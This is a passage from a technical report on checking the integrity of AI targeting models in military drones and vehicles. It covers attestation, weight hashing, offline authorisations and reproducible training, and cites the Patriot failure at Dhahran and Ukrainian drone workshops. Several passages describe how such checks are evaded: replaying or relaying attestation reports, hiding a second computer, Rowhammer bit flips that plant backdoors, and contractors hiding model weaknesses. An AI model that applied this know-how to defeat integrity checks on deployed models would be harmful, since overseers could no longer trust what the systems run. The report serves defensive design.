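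In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintained that these physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for not planning a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is exactly the threat secure enclaves are supposed to guard against. The makers' position is reasonable for a guarded data centre, where few people can reach the machines, but much less reassuring for a server in an armoured vehicle that an enemy might capture.

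AMD has since fixed one flaw that requires physical access to exploit, although it considered the attack out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), published in August, describes the flaw, which could let an attacker run their own code on AMD's security processor. AMD had released the fixes between November 2025 and April 2026. There is no public sign that anyone used the flaw, but systems without the fixes remained exposed.

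These results do not apply directly to a small drone, which would normally use a different kind of processor. But they show that published cost estimates can be a poor guide to how hard an attack is, since the $170,000 figure was wrong by a factor of at least 170.

Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from particular processors known to be in secure places. That should be easier for an armed force than for a cloud customer, because the force owns its machines and can list them. If an enemy captured a vehicle, headquarters could remove its processor from the list, provided somebody reported the loss in time.

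## How a fielded system reports what it is running

The hashes a drone records at start-up stay inside the drone, but the officer who decides whether to launch it may be at a command post miles away. Remote attestation sends that record to a distant computer in a form that altered software on the drone can't fake. This works only while the drone's signing key stays secret. Chuang and colleagues extracted such keys from server processors, and an attacker who did the same to a drone could forge its record.

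### The parties and the exchange

The usual vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which the standards body IETF issued in January 2023 as RFC 9334. The attester is the device that reports on itself, and its report is called evidence. A verifier judges the evidence and passes its finding to a relying party, which decides what to do. On a drone programme, the verifier might be a server at the programme office, and the relying party might be the officer with authority to launch.

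The verifier also relies on two other parties. An endorser, usually the chip's manufacturer, vouches that a signing key belongs to a genuine chip. A reference value provider gives the verifier the expected hashes. For a weapon, this provider should be the authority that signed the manifest. If the model's supplier provided the hashes, it could install an untested model and provide hashes that match it.

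According to a summary in IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, evidence can be too complex for every relying party to assess, so a separate verifier usually assesses it. For example, a launch crew could hardly keep an up-to-date list of hashes for every build of every model.

The exchange has five steps:

1. The verifier picks a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the drone as a challenge.
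2. Protected hardware on the drone gathers the measurements, meaning the start-up record and the hashes of the weights, threshold and target library.
3. The hardware signs the measurements and the nonce together, using a private key that ordinary software cannot read.
4. The verifier checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the nonce is the one it just sent, and that the measurements match the reference values.
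5. The verifier sends its finding to the officer, who decides whether to launch.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the signed report as

σ = Sign_sk(Hash(code), nonce),

where sk is the chip's private key and σ is the resulting signature.

The verifier can report more than a pass or a fail. If a drone still carries release 41, the verifier can report that the software is genuine but one release behind. The officer might accept that for a desert mission but refuse it for one in snow.

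### What goes wrong without the challenge

Suppose the drone signed its measurements without a nonce. An enemy with access to the drone's radio link could record a genuine report on Monday, load altered weights on Tuesday and replay the report. Its signature would be valid and its hashes would match. With a nonce, the report contains Monday's random number, so the verifier rejects it on Tuesday. The chance that the verifier picks the same 256-bit nonce twice is negligible.

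A nonce requires a message in each direction. The IETF describes two other ways to show that evidence is recent. The device can include the time from a synchronised clock, or an identifier that a central source broadcasts to many devices and changes at intervals. Both let an old report pass for a short while, until the time limit expires or the identifier changes.

The IETF draft *Freshness for Evidence in CSRs* (July 2026) applies the nonce to digital certificates. A device asks for a nonce, returns evidence that contains it, and receives a certificate only after the verifier has reported its result. An armed force could use the same sequence to control access to its radio network by giving each drone a certificate that lasts one day. A drone without a recent good report could then not connect.

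Even with a nonce, an altered drone can forward the challenge to an unaltered one and return that drone's answer, so the verifier needs to know which key belongs to which drone. An enemy could also leave the original computer in place to answer challenges and wire in a second computer to select targets. The original computer's report would still be accurate, so finding the second one would take a physical inspection or anti-tamper protection.

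### When the model is large

Hashing a small image model takes a fraction of a second, but a command post might use a language model with billions of weights. Duddu and He tested three such models, with 7 to 9 billion weights each, on a server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor, both running in the protected mode described earlier.

Hashing the weights took 58 to 65 seconds, so the researchers did it once at start-up and kept the result in protected memory. After each run, the system signed a record linking that hash to the input and output, which added at most 0.18% to the running time. The researchers reduced this overhead further by creating a new signing key in protected memory, having the hardware attest to it once, and using it to sign later records.

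Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, used the same kind of server but hashed the model again for each request. A single answer from Llama-3.1-8B, a 15 GB model, took 43.3 seconds with evidence and 14.5 seconds without. For a session of 50 prompts, the system hashed the model only once, so the session took 256 seconds with evidence and 227 seconds without. Evidence added about 29 seconds in both cases. The paper gives the overhead for the single answer as 66% of the total time, which is almost 200% of the time without evidence.

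Hashing the weights once at start-up saves time, but later records are then only as reliable as the memory protection. A targeting server that runs for weeks could rehash its weights occasionally as a precaution, which would take little computing time.

The graphics processor must also provide evidence, because it does most of the model's arithmetic. In the design by Chantasantitam and colleagues, the graphics processor reports its firmware and settings and shows that its protected mode is on. It also shares an encrypted session with the main processor, which prevents someone from substituting another graphics processor after the check.

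For a language model, the evidence should also cover the prompts. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a system for public agencies that use a language model to help score funding applications. Its evidence covers the model, the scoring rules and the prompt template. It also includes separate hashes of the application as submitted and the cleaned-up text that the model received, so an auditor can tell whether someone altered the text along the way. A military system that summarises intelligence could record the same items.

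### Checking a sample of the weights

A device with little protected memory or time can check a random sample of its weights. Suppose a fraction f of the chunks in a weights file is altered. Each randomly chosen chunk has a probability of 1 − f of being unaltered, so the chance that all m chunks in a sample are unaltered is about (1 − f)^m. The chance of detecting the change is therefore about

1 − (1 − f)^m.

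If 1% of the chunks are altered, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. But if only one of the 14,000 chunks in a 14 GB file is altered, the chance of sampling it is about 2%. To reach 95% in a single check, the device would have to hash 13,300 chunks, nearly the whole file.

Repeated checks help if each uses a fresh sample. Checking 300 new chunks every ten seconds would give a better than 50% chance of finding the single altered chunk after a little more than five minutes. That may be soon enough for a server, but a small attack drone could have struck its target by then.

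The sample has to be unpredictable, or an intruder could restore the right chunks just before each check. The protected hardware also has to read the chunks from the memory the model is using, not from a spare copy of the approved file.

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied sampling to language models on an eight-core Arm computer with 16 GB of memory. The aim was to help device makers stop resellers from replacing the installed model. The protected area on such chips normally holds only 10 to 32 MB, so the researchers enlarged it to 512 MB. After every 100 generated tokens (words or parts of words), the system copies a few randomly chosen layers into the protected area and tests them.

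In one of their examples, an attacker has altered 4 of a model's 36 layers and each round tests 4 layers. The chance of missing all the altered layers in one round is

C(32, 4) / C(36, 4) = 35,960 / 58,905 ≈ 61%,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Over ten rounds, or 1,000 tokens, this falls to 0.61^10, about 0.7%. An attacker who altered only one layer would do much better. The chance of missing that layer is 32/36, or 89%, in one round and still 31% after ten.

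The checks added 8 to 9% to the time per token. Running the whole model piece by piece inside the protected area added 473 to 626%.

Zhang and colleagues test each layer for a watermark instead of comparing hashes. Before release, the device maker adjusts the weights slightly so that each layer responds to certain inputs with a secret pattern of bits, averaging 20 bits per layer. In their tests, the pattern disappeared from every layer they retrained, but a small change to the weights could conceivably leave it intact. A hash would reveal any change, and an armed force that knows the exact approved weights could keep the sampling method and hash the copied layers.

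The design has two other weaknesses for military use. It relies on the operating system to report which areas of memory hold the model, so the drone would have to check the operating system first. The device also evaluates its own test results and resets if a test fails, without sending a signed report. Headquarters would see only that the drone had restarted.

### When weights change after the check

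A matching hash shows that the weights were correct when the hardware read them. If something changes them in memory a second later, the drone will use the changed weights even though headquarters has a genuine report that they were correct. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

Changing even one bit of a model's weights can matter. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 from 0 to 1 changes the weight to 32,768, which can outweigh everything else the model computes.

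An intruder who controls the operating system can overwrite weights. An attacker can also change them without permission to write to the memory where they are stored. In some memory chips, repeatedly reading certain rows disturbs the electrical charge in neighbouring rows and flips bits there, an effect known as Rowhammer. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto flipped bits this way in the memory of an NVIDIA graphics card, and a single flip cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. The same year, a team at George Mason University showed that one well-chosen flip could plant a backdoor while leaving the model's ordinary results almost unchanged.

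These attacks require the attacker's program to run on the same machine as the model. They are a realistic risk on a shared server, but less so on a drone that runs only signed software. Radiation and failing hardware can also flip bits, so a drone needs some protection even if no enemy gets near it.

Error-correcting memory, the standard defence, stores extra bits with each piece of data, which normally let it repair one flipped bit and detect two. The Toronto researchers found that turning it on slowed AI work on their card by up to 10% and used about 6% of the memory. Other researchers have bypassed some versions by flipping three or more bits at once.

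The drone can also hash its weights again during flight. For its 50 MB model, a check every ten seconds would use about 2.5% of one processor core's time. A changed weight could then go unnoticed for about ten seconds. The program could reject any weight outside the range found in the approved file, which would catch the jump from 0.5 to 32,768 but not a change that stays within the range. Running the model on a stored test image before an attack would reveal severe damage, though probably not a backdoor.

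Some models are too large to keep in protected memory and have to be read from disk in pieces, so hashing the whole file first would leave the gap open. Chantasantitam and colleagues faced this problem with training data, which a program reads in random order. Their system hashes each record together with its position as it arrives, then multiplies the results:

H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n), keeping the remainder after division by a large prime.

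Multiplying the records' hashes gives the same product in any order. For example, hashes of 5, 7 and 4 multiply to 140, which leaves a remainder of 43 when divided by a toy prime of 97. Including each record's position in the calculation reveals whether someone has swapped two records. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime and takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record.

Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that the method could also cover weights read from disk. At 2.4 milliseconds each, 14,000 chunks would add about 34 seconds to every pass through the model, and a language model makes one pass for each token. The program also gets the result only after it has used all the chunks. A Merkle tree seems better for a weapon, because the program can check each chunk against the root and reject a bad one before using it.

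### Evidence that the model actually ran

Ordinary attestation identifies the installed software, but Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) point out in *VECODI* that it offers "no guarantee over what the device subsequently computes." An altered program could leave the approved model untouched in memory, ignore it, and report a target that the model never detected.

A proof of execution links a result to the run that produced it. The verifier sends the device a challenge and names the program to run. Protected hardware supervises the run and signs the result only if the program finishes without interference. The signature covers the challenge, the program, the model, any settings sent with the request, and the output.

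Kiri and colleagues built this for a cheap Arm microcontroller, a single-chip computer of the kind found in sensors. Its protected memory was 64 KB, too small even for their 76 KB image model, so they left the model and the program that runs it in ordinary memory and put only a small supervisor in the protected area. The supervisor checks the program and model against stored hashes, then locks the memory that holds them so that other software cannot change it. It also blocks all interruptions while the model runs. The program reads the camera itself, so other software cannot substitute a different picture.

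The protected code was 1,523 lines long, compared with 34,865 if the whole program had been protected. Less code means fewer places for a mistake that would let an intruder reach the signing key. In the researchers' tests, the device rejected replayed requests and blocked attempts by other software to read the protected weights or change the protected code.

The reported added time is 0.83 milliseconds on a run of 1.16 seconds, or 0.07%. That excludes the 230 milliseconds needed to sign the proof, because the comparison system would also have to sign its results. For a drone that currently signs nothing, the added time would be about 20%. The chip can do nothing else while the model runs, which takes more than a second, so a drone would need a separate processor to stay in the air.

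The hardware and overheads of the four designs differ widely:

| Design | Hardware | Models tested | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Arm computer with 512 MB of protected memory | 1 to 15 billion weights | 8–9% per token |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Intel server with NVIDIA H100 | About 4 to 8 billion weights, for answering prompts | About 29 seconds per session for the largest |
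| Duddu and He | Intel server with NVIDIA H100 | 7 to 9 billion weights | About a minute at start-up, then up to 0.18% |
| Kiri and colleagues | Arm microcontroller with 64 KB of protected memory | A 76 KB image model | 0.83 milliseconds, plus 230 to sign |

The two server designs could suit a command post, and the Arm computer resembles what a vehicle or larger drone might carry. The microcontroller could run a simple sensor but not the drone's 50 MB recognition model. None of the teams tested a weapon. Kiri and colleagues' locked memory would stop other software from writing to the weights, but it might not stop bit flips from deliberately induced hardware faults, which they exclude.

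### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A cryptographic proof of inference shows that a particular model produced a particular output, without relying on a protected chip. The model's owner first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The computer that runs the model then produces a proof that its arithmetic is consistent with those weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier learns nothing else about the weights.

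Checking such a proof can take far less work than repeating the calculation. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a computer claims that tables A and B multiply to give C, and each table has 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion individual multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

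A × (B × r) = C × r.

This check takes about 50 million multiplications, and an incorrect C will almost certainly fail it. Proof systems combine such checks with cryptography that hides the weights.

Producing the proof is much slower than running the model. The computer has to commit to the model's intermediate results as well as its weights. Simple operations, such as choosing the larger of two numbers, can turn into many equations. The proof systems also work with whole numbers, so engineers usually have to round the weights first, which creates another build for the authority to test.

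In 2021, the zkCNN system took 88 seconds to prove one result from an image classifier with 15 million weights. By 2025, zkGPT could prove a run of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, in under 25 seconds. The 2024 zkLLM paper reported a time of just under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. Faster systems may exist now, but in April 2026 Bicakci still considered the method too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of weights.

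These times are much too long for a targeting decision. A drone flying at 30 metres per second would cover 750 metres in 25 seconds and more than 2.6 kilometres in 88. The researchers also used far more powerful computers than a small drone carries. Even an instant proof would not show which model was steering the drone, because altered software could use the approved model to produce the proof and a different one to steer.

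The proofs could be more useful after a mission, for checking whether the approved model would have labelled a recorded image as a tank. They would be worth the wait mainly for someone who is not allowed to see the weights, such as a foreign buyer. Investigators who have the weights can run the model on the image again in a fraction of a second.

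## Checking systems that are out of contact or under attack

A verifier can challenge a drone only while messages pass in both directions, and near the front they often don't. An enemy may jam the radio, hills may block it, or the crew may keep the drone silent because a transmission could reveal its position. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) warns that intermittent or lossy links could make attestation unreliable, and leaves lightweight, distributed protocols for fleets of small drones to future research.

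Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), they make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. A drone on a cable could answer a challenge in flight, but the cable ends at the operator's position, which would need its own link to headquarters or a copy of the reference values.

### Which checks need a link

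| Check | Link needed | What the drone must have on board |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on a release | None | The authority's public key |
| Hash comparison and refusal to start | None | The signed manifest |
| Release of a sealed key | None | A security chip holding the key |
| Expiry of an authorisation | None | A trustworthy clock |
| Notice that a release or key is no longer valid | One-way, to the drone | The authority's public key |
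| New reference values | One-way, to the drone | The authority's public key |
| Live challenge | Two-way | A protected signing key |

A drone keeping radio silence can still receive a signed withdrawal notice over a one-way link, although the authority won't know whether it arrived. Jamming can have the opposite effect because it drowns out signals at the receiver. A drone in a jammed area may miss the notice while its own transmissions still reach the command post.

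### Authorisations that expire

Before a 30-day patrol, a ground vehicle's crew can connect the vehicle to a verifier at base. If the vehicle passes, the verifier signs an authorisation containing the vehicle's identity, the top-level hash of release 42 and an expiry date. At every start, and again before arming a weapon, the vehicle's computer checks the authorisation's signature, hash and date.

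If the authority withdraws release 42 just after the vehicle leaves, a 30-day authorisation lets the vehicle keep running it for up to 30 days. A 7-day authorisation limits this to a week, but it disables the vehicle on day 8 of the patrol even if nothing is wrong.

A rough calculation shows how much the shorter lifetime costs. Assume that the authority withdraws a release once a year on average, on an unpredictable date, and that the vehicle has no contact during its patrol. With a 30-day lifetime, the vehicle spends an average of

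30² / (2 × 365) ≈ 1.23 days

per patrol on a withdrawn version. With a 7-day lifetime the average is about 0.07 days, but the vehicle is out of action for 23 days. The shorter lifetime is worthwhile only if a day on a withdrawn version does about 20 times as much harm as a day without the vehicle. That could be true of a model that mistakes buses for tanks, but probably not of one that sometimes misses tanks in snow.

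The authority can make this choice less stark by authorising different functions for different periods. If the weapon's authorisation lasts 7 days and the rest of the vehicle's lasts 30, the vehicle becomes an unarmed scout on day 8.

Short broadcasts can also renew an authorisation. Frolikov, Prapty and Kim (2025), in *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)*, use a hash chain to prove that requests to a large group of devices are genuine, and the same method would suit renewals. The authority picks a secret number x₀ and hashes it 30 times:

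x₁ = H(x₀), x₂ = H(x₁), … , x₃₀ = H(x₂₉).

The authority loads x₃₀ into the vehicles before they leave and broadcasts x₂₉ on day 1. Each vehicle hashes x₂₉, checks that the result is x₃₀, and extends its authorisation to seven days after day 1. Nobody can calculate x₂₈ from x₂₉, so only the authority can issue the next day's value. A vehicle that misses four broadcasts can still check the fifth by hashing it five times to get the last value it accepted.

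Each value is 32 bytes, which a slow radio can send in about a tenth of a second at 2,400 bits per second. The authority withdraws the release by stopping the broadcasts. No vehicle can then run it for more than seven days, and a vehicle on a valid release stops only if it receives no value for a week.

### False satellite time

Many vehicles use the time from navigation satellites, such as GPS, to check whether an authorisation has expired. The satellites' signals are weak by the time they arrive, so an enemy can transmit stronger false ones. The enemy could set a drone's clock back so that it accepts an expired authorisation, or forward so that it rejects a valid one.

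False GPS signals have pushed an airliner's clocks forward. *The unexpected effects of GPS spoofing on aviation safety* (2025), by the British security company Pen Test Partners, reports that digital certificates on board became invalid and the passenger Wi-Fi failed. Most modern aircraft also use signed software, and checking the vendor's certificate requires the correct time. Many GPS receivers accept a jump forward in time but not a jump back, so a false time is hard to correct. In one case, engineers had to reload several systems and the aircraft was out of service for two weeks.

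The company's founder, Ken Munro, told Reuters about an airliner whose clocks jumped forward by years, cutting off its encrypted communications, but didn't name the airline (The Star, *GPS spoofers 'hack time' on commercial airlines, researchers say*, 2024). Both accounts come from the same company and may well describe the same aircraft.

A drone can use its own battery-powered clock to guard against false satellite time. Frolikov and colleagues put the price of a clock chip at under $0.60. A clock that drifts by 100 parts per million gains or loses less than 9 seconds a day, or about 4 minutes in 30 days. The drone could therefore ignore any satellite time that differs from its own by more than 5 minutes. The authority could also limit an authorisation to a fixed number of flights, which a hardware counter can enforce without a clock.

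### Local checks and logs

The drone's start-up check works without a link, but it can't detect that the authority has withdrawn approval for a version since the drone left base. Headquarters also doesn't learn the result until the drone regains contact or returns.

A crew could carry a tablet that holds the reference values and connect it to the drone by cable. The tablet can issue a live challenge without using the radio, and a courier can bring it new reference values. An enemy who captured the tablet would get hashes and public keys, which don't help forge a report.

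Devices that are out of contact can keep a log for later inspection. *ERASMUS* (2017) describes a design in which unattended devices measure themselves on a schedule and a verifier collects the results afterwards. Recording one hash an hour for 30 days produces 720 hashes, or about 23 KB. If the hardware protects the log, an inspector could discover that someone changed a vehicle's weights for three hours and then restored them. However, the inspector may discover the change only after the vehicle has carried out a strike, and an attack drone that explodes on its target destroys its log.

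### Vehicles that check one another

Vehicles that have lost contact with headquarters may still be within radio range of each other. SEDA, the first protocol for attesting large groups, arranges devices in a tree. Each device checks the ones below it and passes a combined result upwards. According to *SEDAT* (2021), a central verifier can assess a million devices this way in seconds.

Because the devices take their measurements at different times, malware could avoid detection by moving between them. If drone A is checked at noon and drone B a minute later, malware on B could copy itself to A after A's check and erase itself from B before B's, so both drones would pass.

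Frolikov and colleagues designed a protocol called TRAIN to close this gap. The verifier broadcasts a request with an appointed time, and the devices pass it down the tree. At that time, every device prepares a short report and sends it back. The verifier then lists which devices passed, failed or didn't reply. Protected hardware records when a device's program memory last changed, and the device reports that time instead of hashing its whole memory. A variant blocks unauthorised changes altogether. Preparing a report took about 30 milliseconds on a slow 8 MHz chip.

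The researchers simulated networks of 10 to 1,000,000 devices. When each device had a direct link to the verifier, a check took 343 milliseconds regardless of the number of devices. That figure seems to ignore competition for the radio channel. Each report contains at least 64 bytes, so 1,000 drones sharing one channel at the simulated speed of 250 kilobits per second would need about 2 seconds just to send their reports. The physical prototype consisted of three circuit boards wired to a laptop.

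TRAIN also requires every device to stay connected to the verifier throughout the check, and it assumes there is no jamming or physical attack. A unit at the front can't count on either condition. Older protocols have similar limits. *ERASMUS* points out that SEDA and two of its successors need a network that stays almost unchanged during the check, and *PADS* (2018) criticizes a protocol for requiring full connectivity. Frolikov and colleagues mention two designs closer to a drone unit's needs. SALAD spreads the results among all the devices to cope with broken links, and DIAT, built for the PX4 drone autopilot, lets each machine check others as well as report on itself.

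Another protocol, DARPA, is meant to detect capture, on the assumption that an enemy needs time to open a device. Neighbouring devices exchange regular messages, and if one falls silent for too long, the others report it to the verifier (summarised in *ESAU*, Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). In battle, a silent drone is more likely to be jammed, hiding or destroyed than captured. ESAU relies on a cloud service to relay checks between the owner and the devices, so it would not help a unit that has lost its connection.

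Drones that left base together also have the same reference values, so they would all approve a release that was withdrawn after they left. A drone that arrives later could bring the signed withdrawal notice and pass it to the others.

### What to do when a check fails

A drone that won't start after failing its check cannot attack the wrong target, but false alarms also ground sound drones. If the check wrongly blocks 0.5% of sound drones, a launch of 1,000 loses about five. If an enemy has altered one drone in 10,000, only about one blocked drone in 50 will have been altered. Crews who see that many false alarms will probably look for a way to switch the check off.

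Repeating a failed check helps if a random error, such as a bad memory read, caused the failure. If the two attempts fail independently, the false-refusal rate falls to 0.0025%, or one drone in 40,000. Repeating the check won't help if someone installed the wrong target library.

If a drone's software fails a check in flight, blocking that software from running could cause a crash. The drone could instead return to base, provided that its flight software is separate from the part that failed. It could also fall back to an older version, but only one that the authority still approves.

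A reconnaissance drone that fails its weapons check is still useful with its weapons locked. The lock has to be a separate circuit that blocks the firing signal until it receives proof of a successful check. If the main computer controlled the lock, altered software could open it.

The response should also depend on what failed. If the files match but the authorisation expired yesterday, a commander might reasonably extend it for a day, with a second officer's agreement and a permanent record. If the weights don't match the manifest, the drone should try to restore them from its spare copy and keep its weapons locked if that fails. An air-defence battery is a harder case because the people it protects could die if it shuts down. It should probably warn its crew and let them decide whether to shut it down.

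If a drone refuses to operate when a check fails, an enemy can ground it by damaging a good file, blocking renewals or pushing its clock forward, without getting it to accept an altered file. *SEDAT* notes that in group attestation, an attacker can disturb a large network by targeting one device. Designers should therefore ensure that no single fault can ground the whole fleet. If 1,000 drones have authorisations that expire on the same day, jamming renewals that day grounds them all. If the expiry dates are spread evenly over 30 days, a week of jamming grounds about 233.

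### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot air-defence battery that should have engaged the missile was running its current software, and investigators reported no hardware fault. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a calculation that became less accurate the longer the battery ran.

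The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count for use in predicting a missile's path. Its 24-bit registers lost a little precision in the conversion, and the error grew with the count. After 8 hours, the area where the radar looked for the missile had shifted by 55 metres. After about 20 hours, the missile would fall outside that area. The battery at Dhahran had run for about 100 hours, which shifted the area by 687 metres.

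The Army had known about the problem for two weeks. On 11 February, the Patriot project office received Israeli data that showed the shift after 8 hours. It released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February, it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how many hours were too many, because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose targets. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack. Army officials attributed the delay to the time needed to arrange air and ground transport in wartime.

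That battery would have passed every check of its files against an approved baseline. If the Army had withdrawn the old version on 16 February and the battery had obeyed by shutting down, Dhahran would have lost its protection for ten days. The old software still worked for several hours at a time, and a restart, which took 60 to 90 seconds, reset the clock. A signed notice telling crews to restart every 8 hours would have been far better than a withdrawal or a vague warning. Authorities should therefore be able to attach operating limits to a release as well as cancel it.

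The case is strong evidence that slow updates can lead to deaths, although GAO did not establish that a Patriot with the corrected software would have hit this Scud. It doesn't show that the Army should have skipped testing, because the fix was ready five days after the Israeli data arrived and most of the delay came afterwards. Sending signed files over whatever link is available can shorten that later delay.

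A faulty update can also do more damage than a late one. CrowdStrike's faulty update reached millions of computers within 78 minutes. Six Patriot batteries protected Dhahran's airfields and ports, and a bad release installed on all of them at once could have disabled all six. Updating one battery at a time would have left the other five working, both if the release was bad and during the shutdown of at least 1 to 2 hours that each installation required. The Army changed the software six times during the conflict.

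The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders declined to attach external ones because they feared an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders used recorders and sent the data to the US Army. Crews may distrust verification equipment because they fear the same kind of shutdown, so engineers need to show that a logging device cannot stop the weapon.

### Firmware from front-line workshops in Ukraine

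Central approval depends on units running what the programme office sends them. In Ukraine, many units modify their own drones. *Унікальний досвід ЗСУ*, a report by Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service (Радіо Свобода), describes a workshop near the front that belongs to the 14th Brigade's Sapsan battalion. A soldier there says the workshop sometimes completely replaces a drone's military firmware to suit the unit's tasks. The battalion's commander considers state procurement too slow for such changes. Dozens of similar workshops operate along the Ukrainian side of the front.

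Jamming is a major reason for the hurry. TechRadar's *The second life of drones* reports that a radio frequency that stayed usable for six months in 2023 now lasts three months or less, and that state orders of 10,000 to 20,000 drones can be obsolete by the time they arrive. An officer in Ukraine's First Corps Azov argues that every unit should have its own drone laboratory (TechRadar's *Ukrainian UAV expert warns US off-the-shelf drones will fail to survive EW*).

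Russia's defence ministry claims that one of its field workshops gives each drone individual firmware and sends it straight to the front, according to Sputnik's *Russian Troops Turn Front-Line Workshops into Drone Upgrade Hubs* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and offers no independent confirmation. If the claim is true, 1,000 drones could have 1,000 different firmware hashes, and headquarters would have no common reference value to compare them with. The variation may also limit what an enemy can learn about other drones by reading the code of a captured one. Матюшенко, in *Що бачить російський дрон. Українська РЕБ-майстерня зчитує коди російських БпЛА*, describes a Ukrainian workshop that reads the code of captured Russian drones.

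These accounts concern radios, cameras and general firmware, and none describes a workshop changing the weights of a target-recognition model. But a hardware change can also affect such a model. The Sapsan soldier describes replacing day cameras with night cameras. A model trained on daylight images would then receive images it had not been tested on, while its weights still matched the manifest. The drone's computer could detect the swap if the manifest listed the approved camera types and each camera could prove its type.

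The Sapsan workshop tests its drones over several days. If a drone has to carry 1 kg of explosive, the staff load it with 2 kg. These tests can show whether the drone flies, but not whether its model can tell a tractor from a gun.

If a start-up check rejected all local firmware, the enemy could soon jam the drones, and units would have a strong reason to remove the check. It would be better to let workshops sign changes to the radio and flight settings with their own key, while the drone still required the central authority's signature for the weights, confidence threshold and target library. The workshop would record the hash of each firmware version it installed and send the list to the programme office when it next had a connection. The radio would need its own processor, or at least strict separation from the targeting software, because otherwise the workshop's firmware could change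 the protected files.

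## Reproducing training runs to confirm where a model came from

A contractor could lie about how it trained the drone's model, and neither a signature nor a matching hash would reveal the lie. An auditor could test the contractor's account by repeating the training and comparing the results, much as a second team can rebuild ordinary software from its source code. Repeating a training run is harder because the same training procedure can produce different weights on different machines.

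### What a training record has to contain

A training program changes the weights in many small steps. At each step it takes a batch of examples, measures the model's errors on them, calculates how changing each weight would affect those errors (the gradient), and adjusts the weights. Each version of the weights depends on the one before, so to repeat the run an auditor needs everything that influenced any step.

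| Item | What the record should hold |
|---|---|
| Data and order | A hash of every example and its label, and the sequence in which the program used them |
| Code | The hash of the training program |
| Starting point | The starting weights, and the random seeds (numbers from which the program generates its random choices) |
| Hyperparameters | Settings such as the batch size and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights |
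| Hardware and libraries | The type and number of processors, and the version of each piece of supporting software |
| Checkpoints | Copies of the weights saved during the run, with the running averages that the program uses to size its adjustments |

The contractor should send the authority hashes of these items as the run proceeds. A contractor that wrote the record afterwards could look for a dataset that seemed to explain the finished weights. The authority should also choose the random seeds. Otherwise the contractor could train the model with 1,000 different seeds and submit whichever version had a weakness it wanted, along with an accurate record.

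### Why identical recipes give different weights

Computers round most numbers to fit a fixed number of bits. In the common 32-bit format, the numbers that a computer can store near 100 million are 8 apart. As a result,

(10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 1,

but

10^8 + (−10^8 + 1) = 0.

In the second sum, the computer first works out −99,999,999. It can't store that number, so it rounds it to −100,000,000 and the 1 disappears.

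Training involves enormous numbers of such sums. A graphics processor splits each long sum among many small processing units and combines their partial results. Chips with different numbers of units split the work differently, so they add the same numbers in a different order. Delays in reading memory can also change the order (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*). In an example from *Hawkeye* (2026), the same calculation returns 0 on one NVIDIA chip, the L40S, and 0.0020 on another, the A100.

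Chips also differ in whether they round once or twice when calculating a × b + c. Apple's graphics processors replace the smallest numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same seed can also produce different random numbers on different chips. Many training programs have a "deterministic" mode, but it makes a run repeatable only on the same kind of machine.

These differences are tiny at first, but they can grow because each step starts from the previous step's result. Srivastava and colleagues trained models on three types of NVIDIA processor with the same software, seed and deterministic settings, and the weights drifted further apart as training went on. Such models can have similar overall accuracy and still disagree about particular inputs. An auditor who retrains the drone's model and gets a different hash therefore can't tell whether the contractor lied. Comparing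 accuracy won't show this either, because a model with a backdoor can score just as well on ordinary pictures.

### Making a run repeat exactly

One solution is to make every chip do its arithmetic in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) describes RepOps, a software library from the company Gensyn that does this. When a program multiplies two tables of numbers, each entry in the result is a separate sum. RepOps lets the chip compute many entries at once but always adds the terms within each entry in the same order.

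RepOps increased the time needed to train a language model with about 1 billion weights by 67% on an A100 processor and by 374% on an older T4 chip. Each test used a single processor, whereas developers spread large training runs over many.

Gensyn has since extended the method to a run on 48 NVIDIA H100 processors. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *OPEN-1B* that they trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens of text in 29.5 days. This appears to be the largest training run that others can repeat bit for bit. The data order depends only on the seed and the list of data files, so it stays the same however many processors share the work. The system hashed the data, weights and gradients at each of the 80,957 steps, and Gensyn published a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

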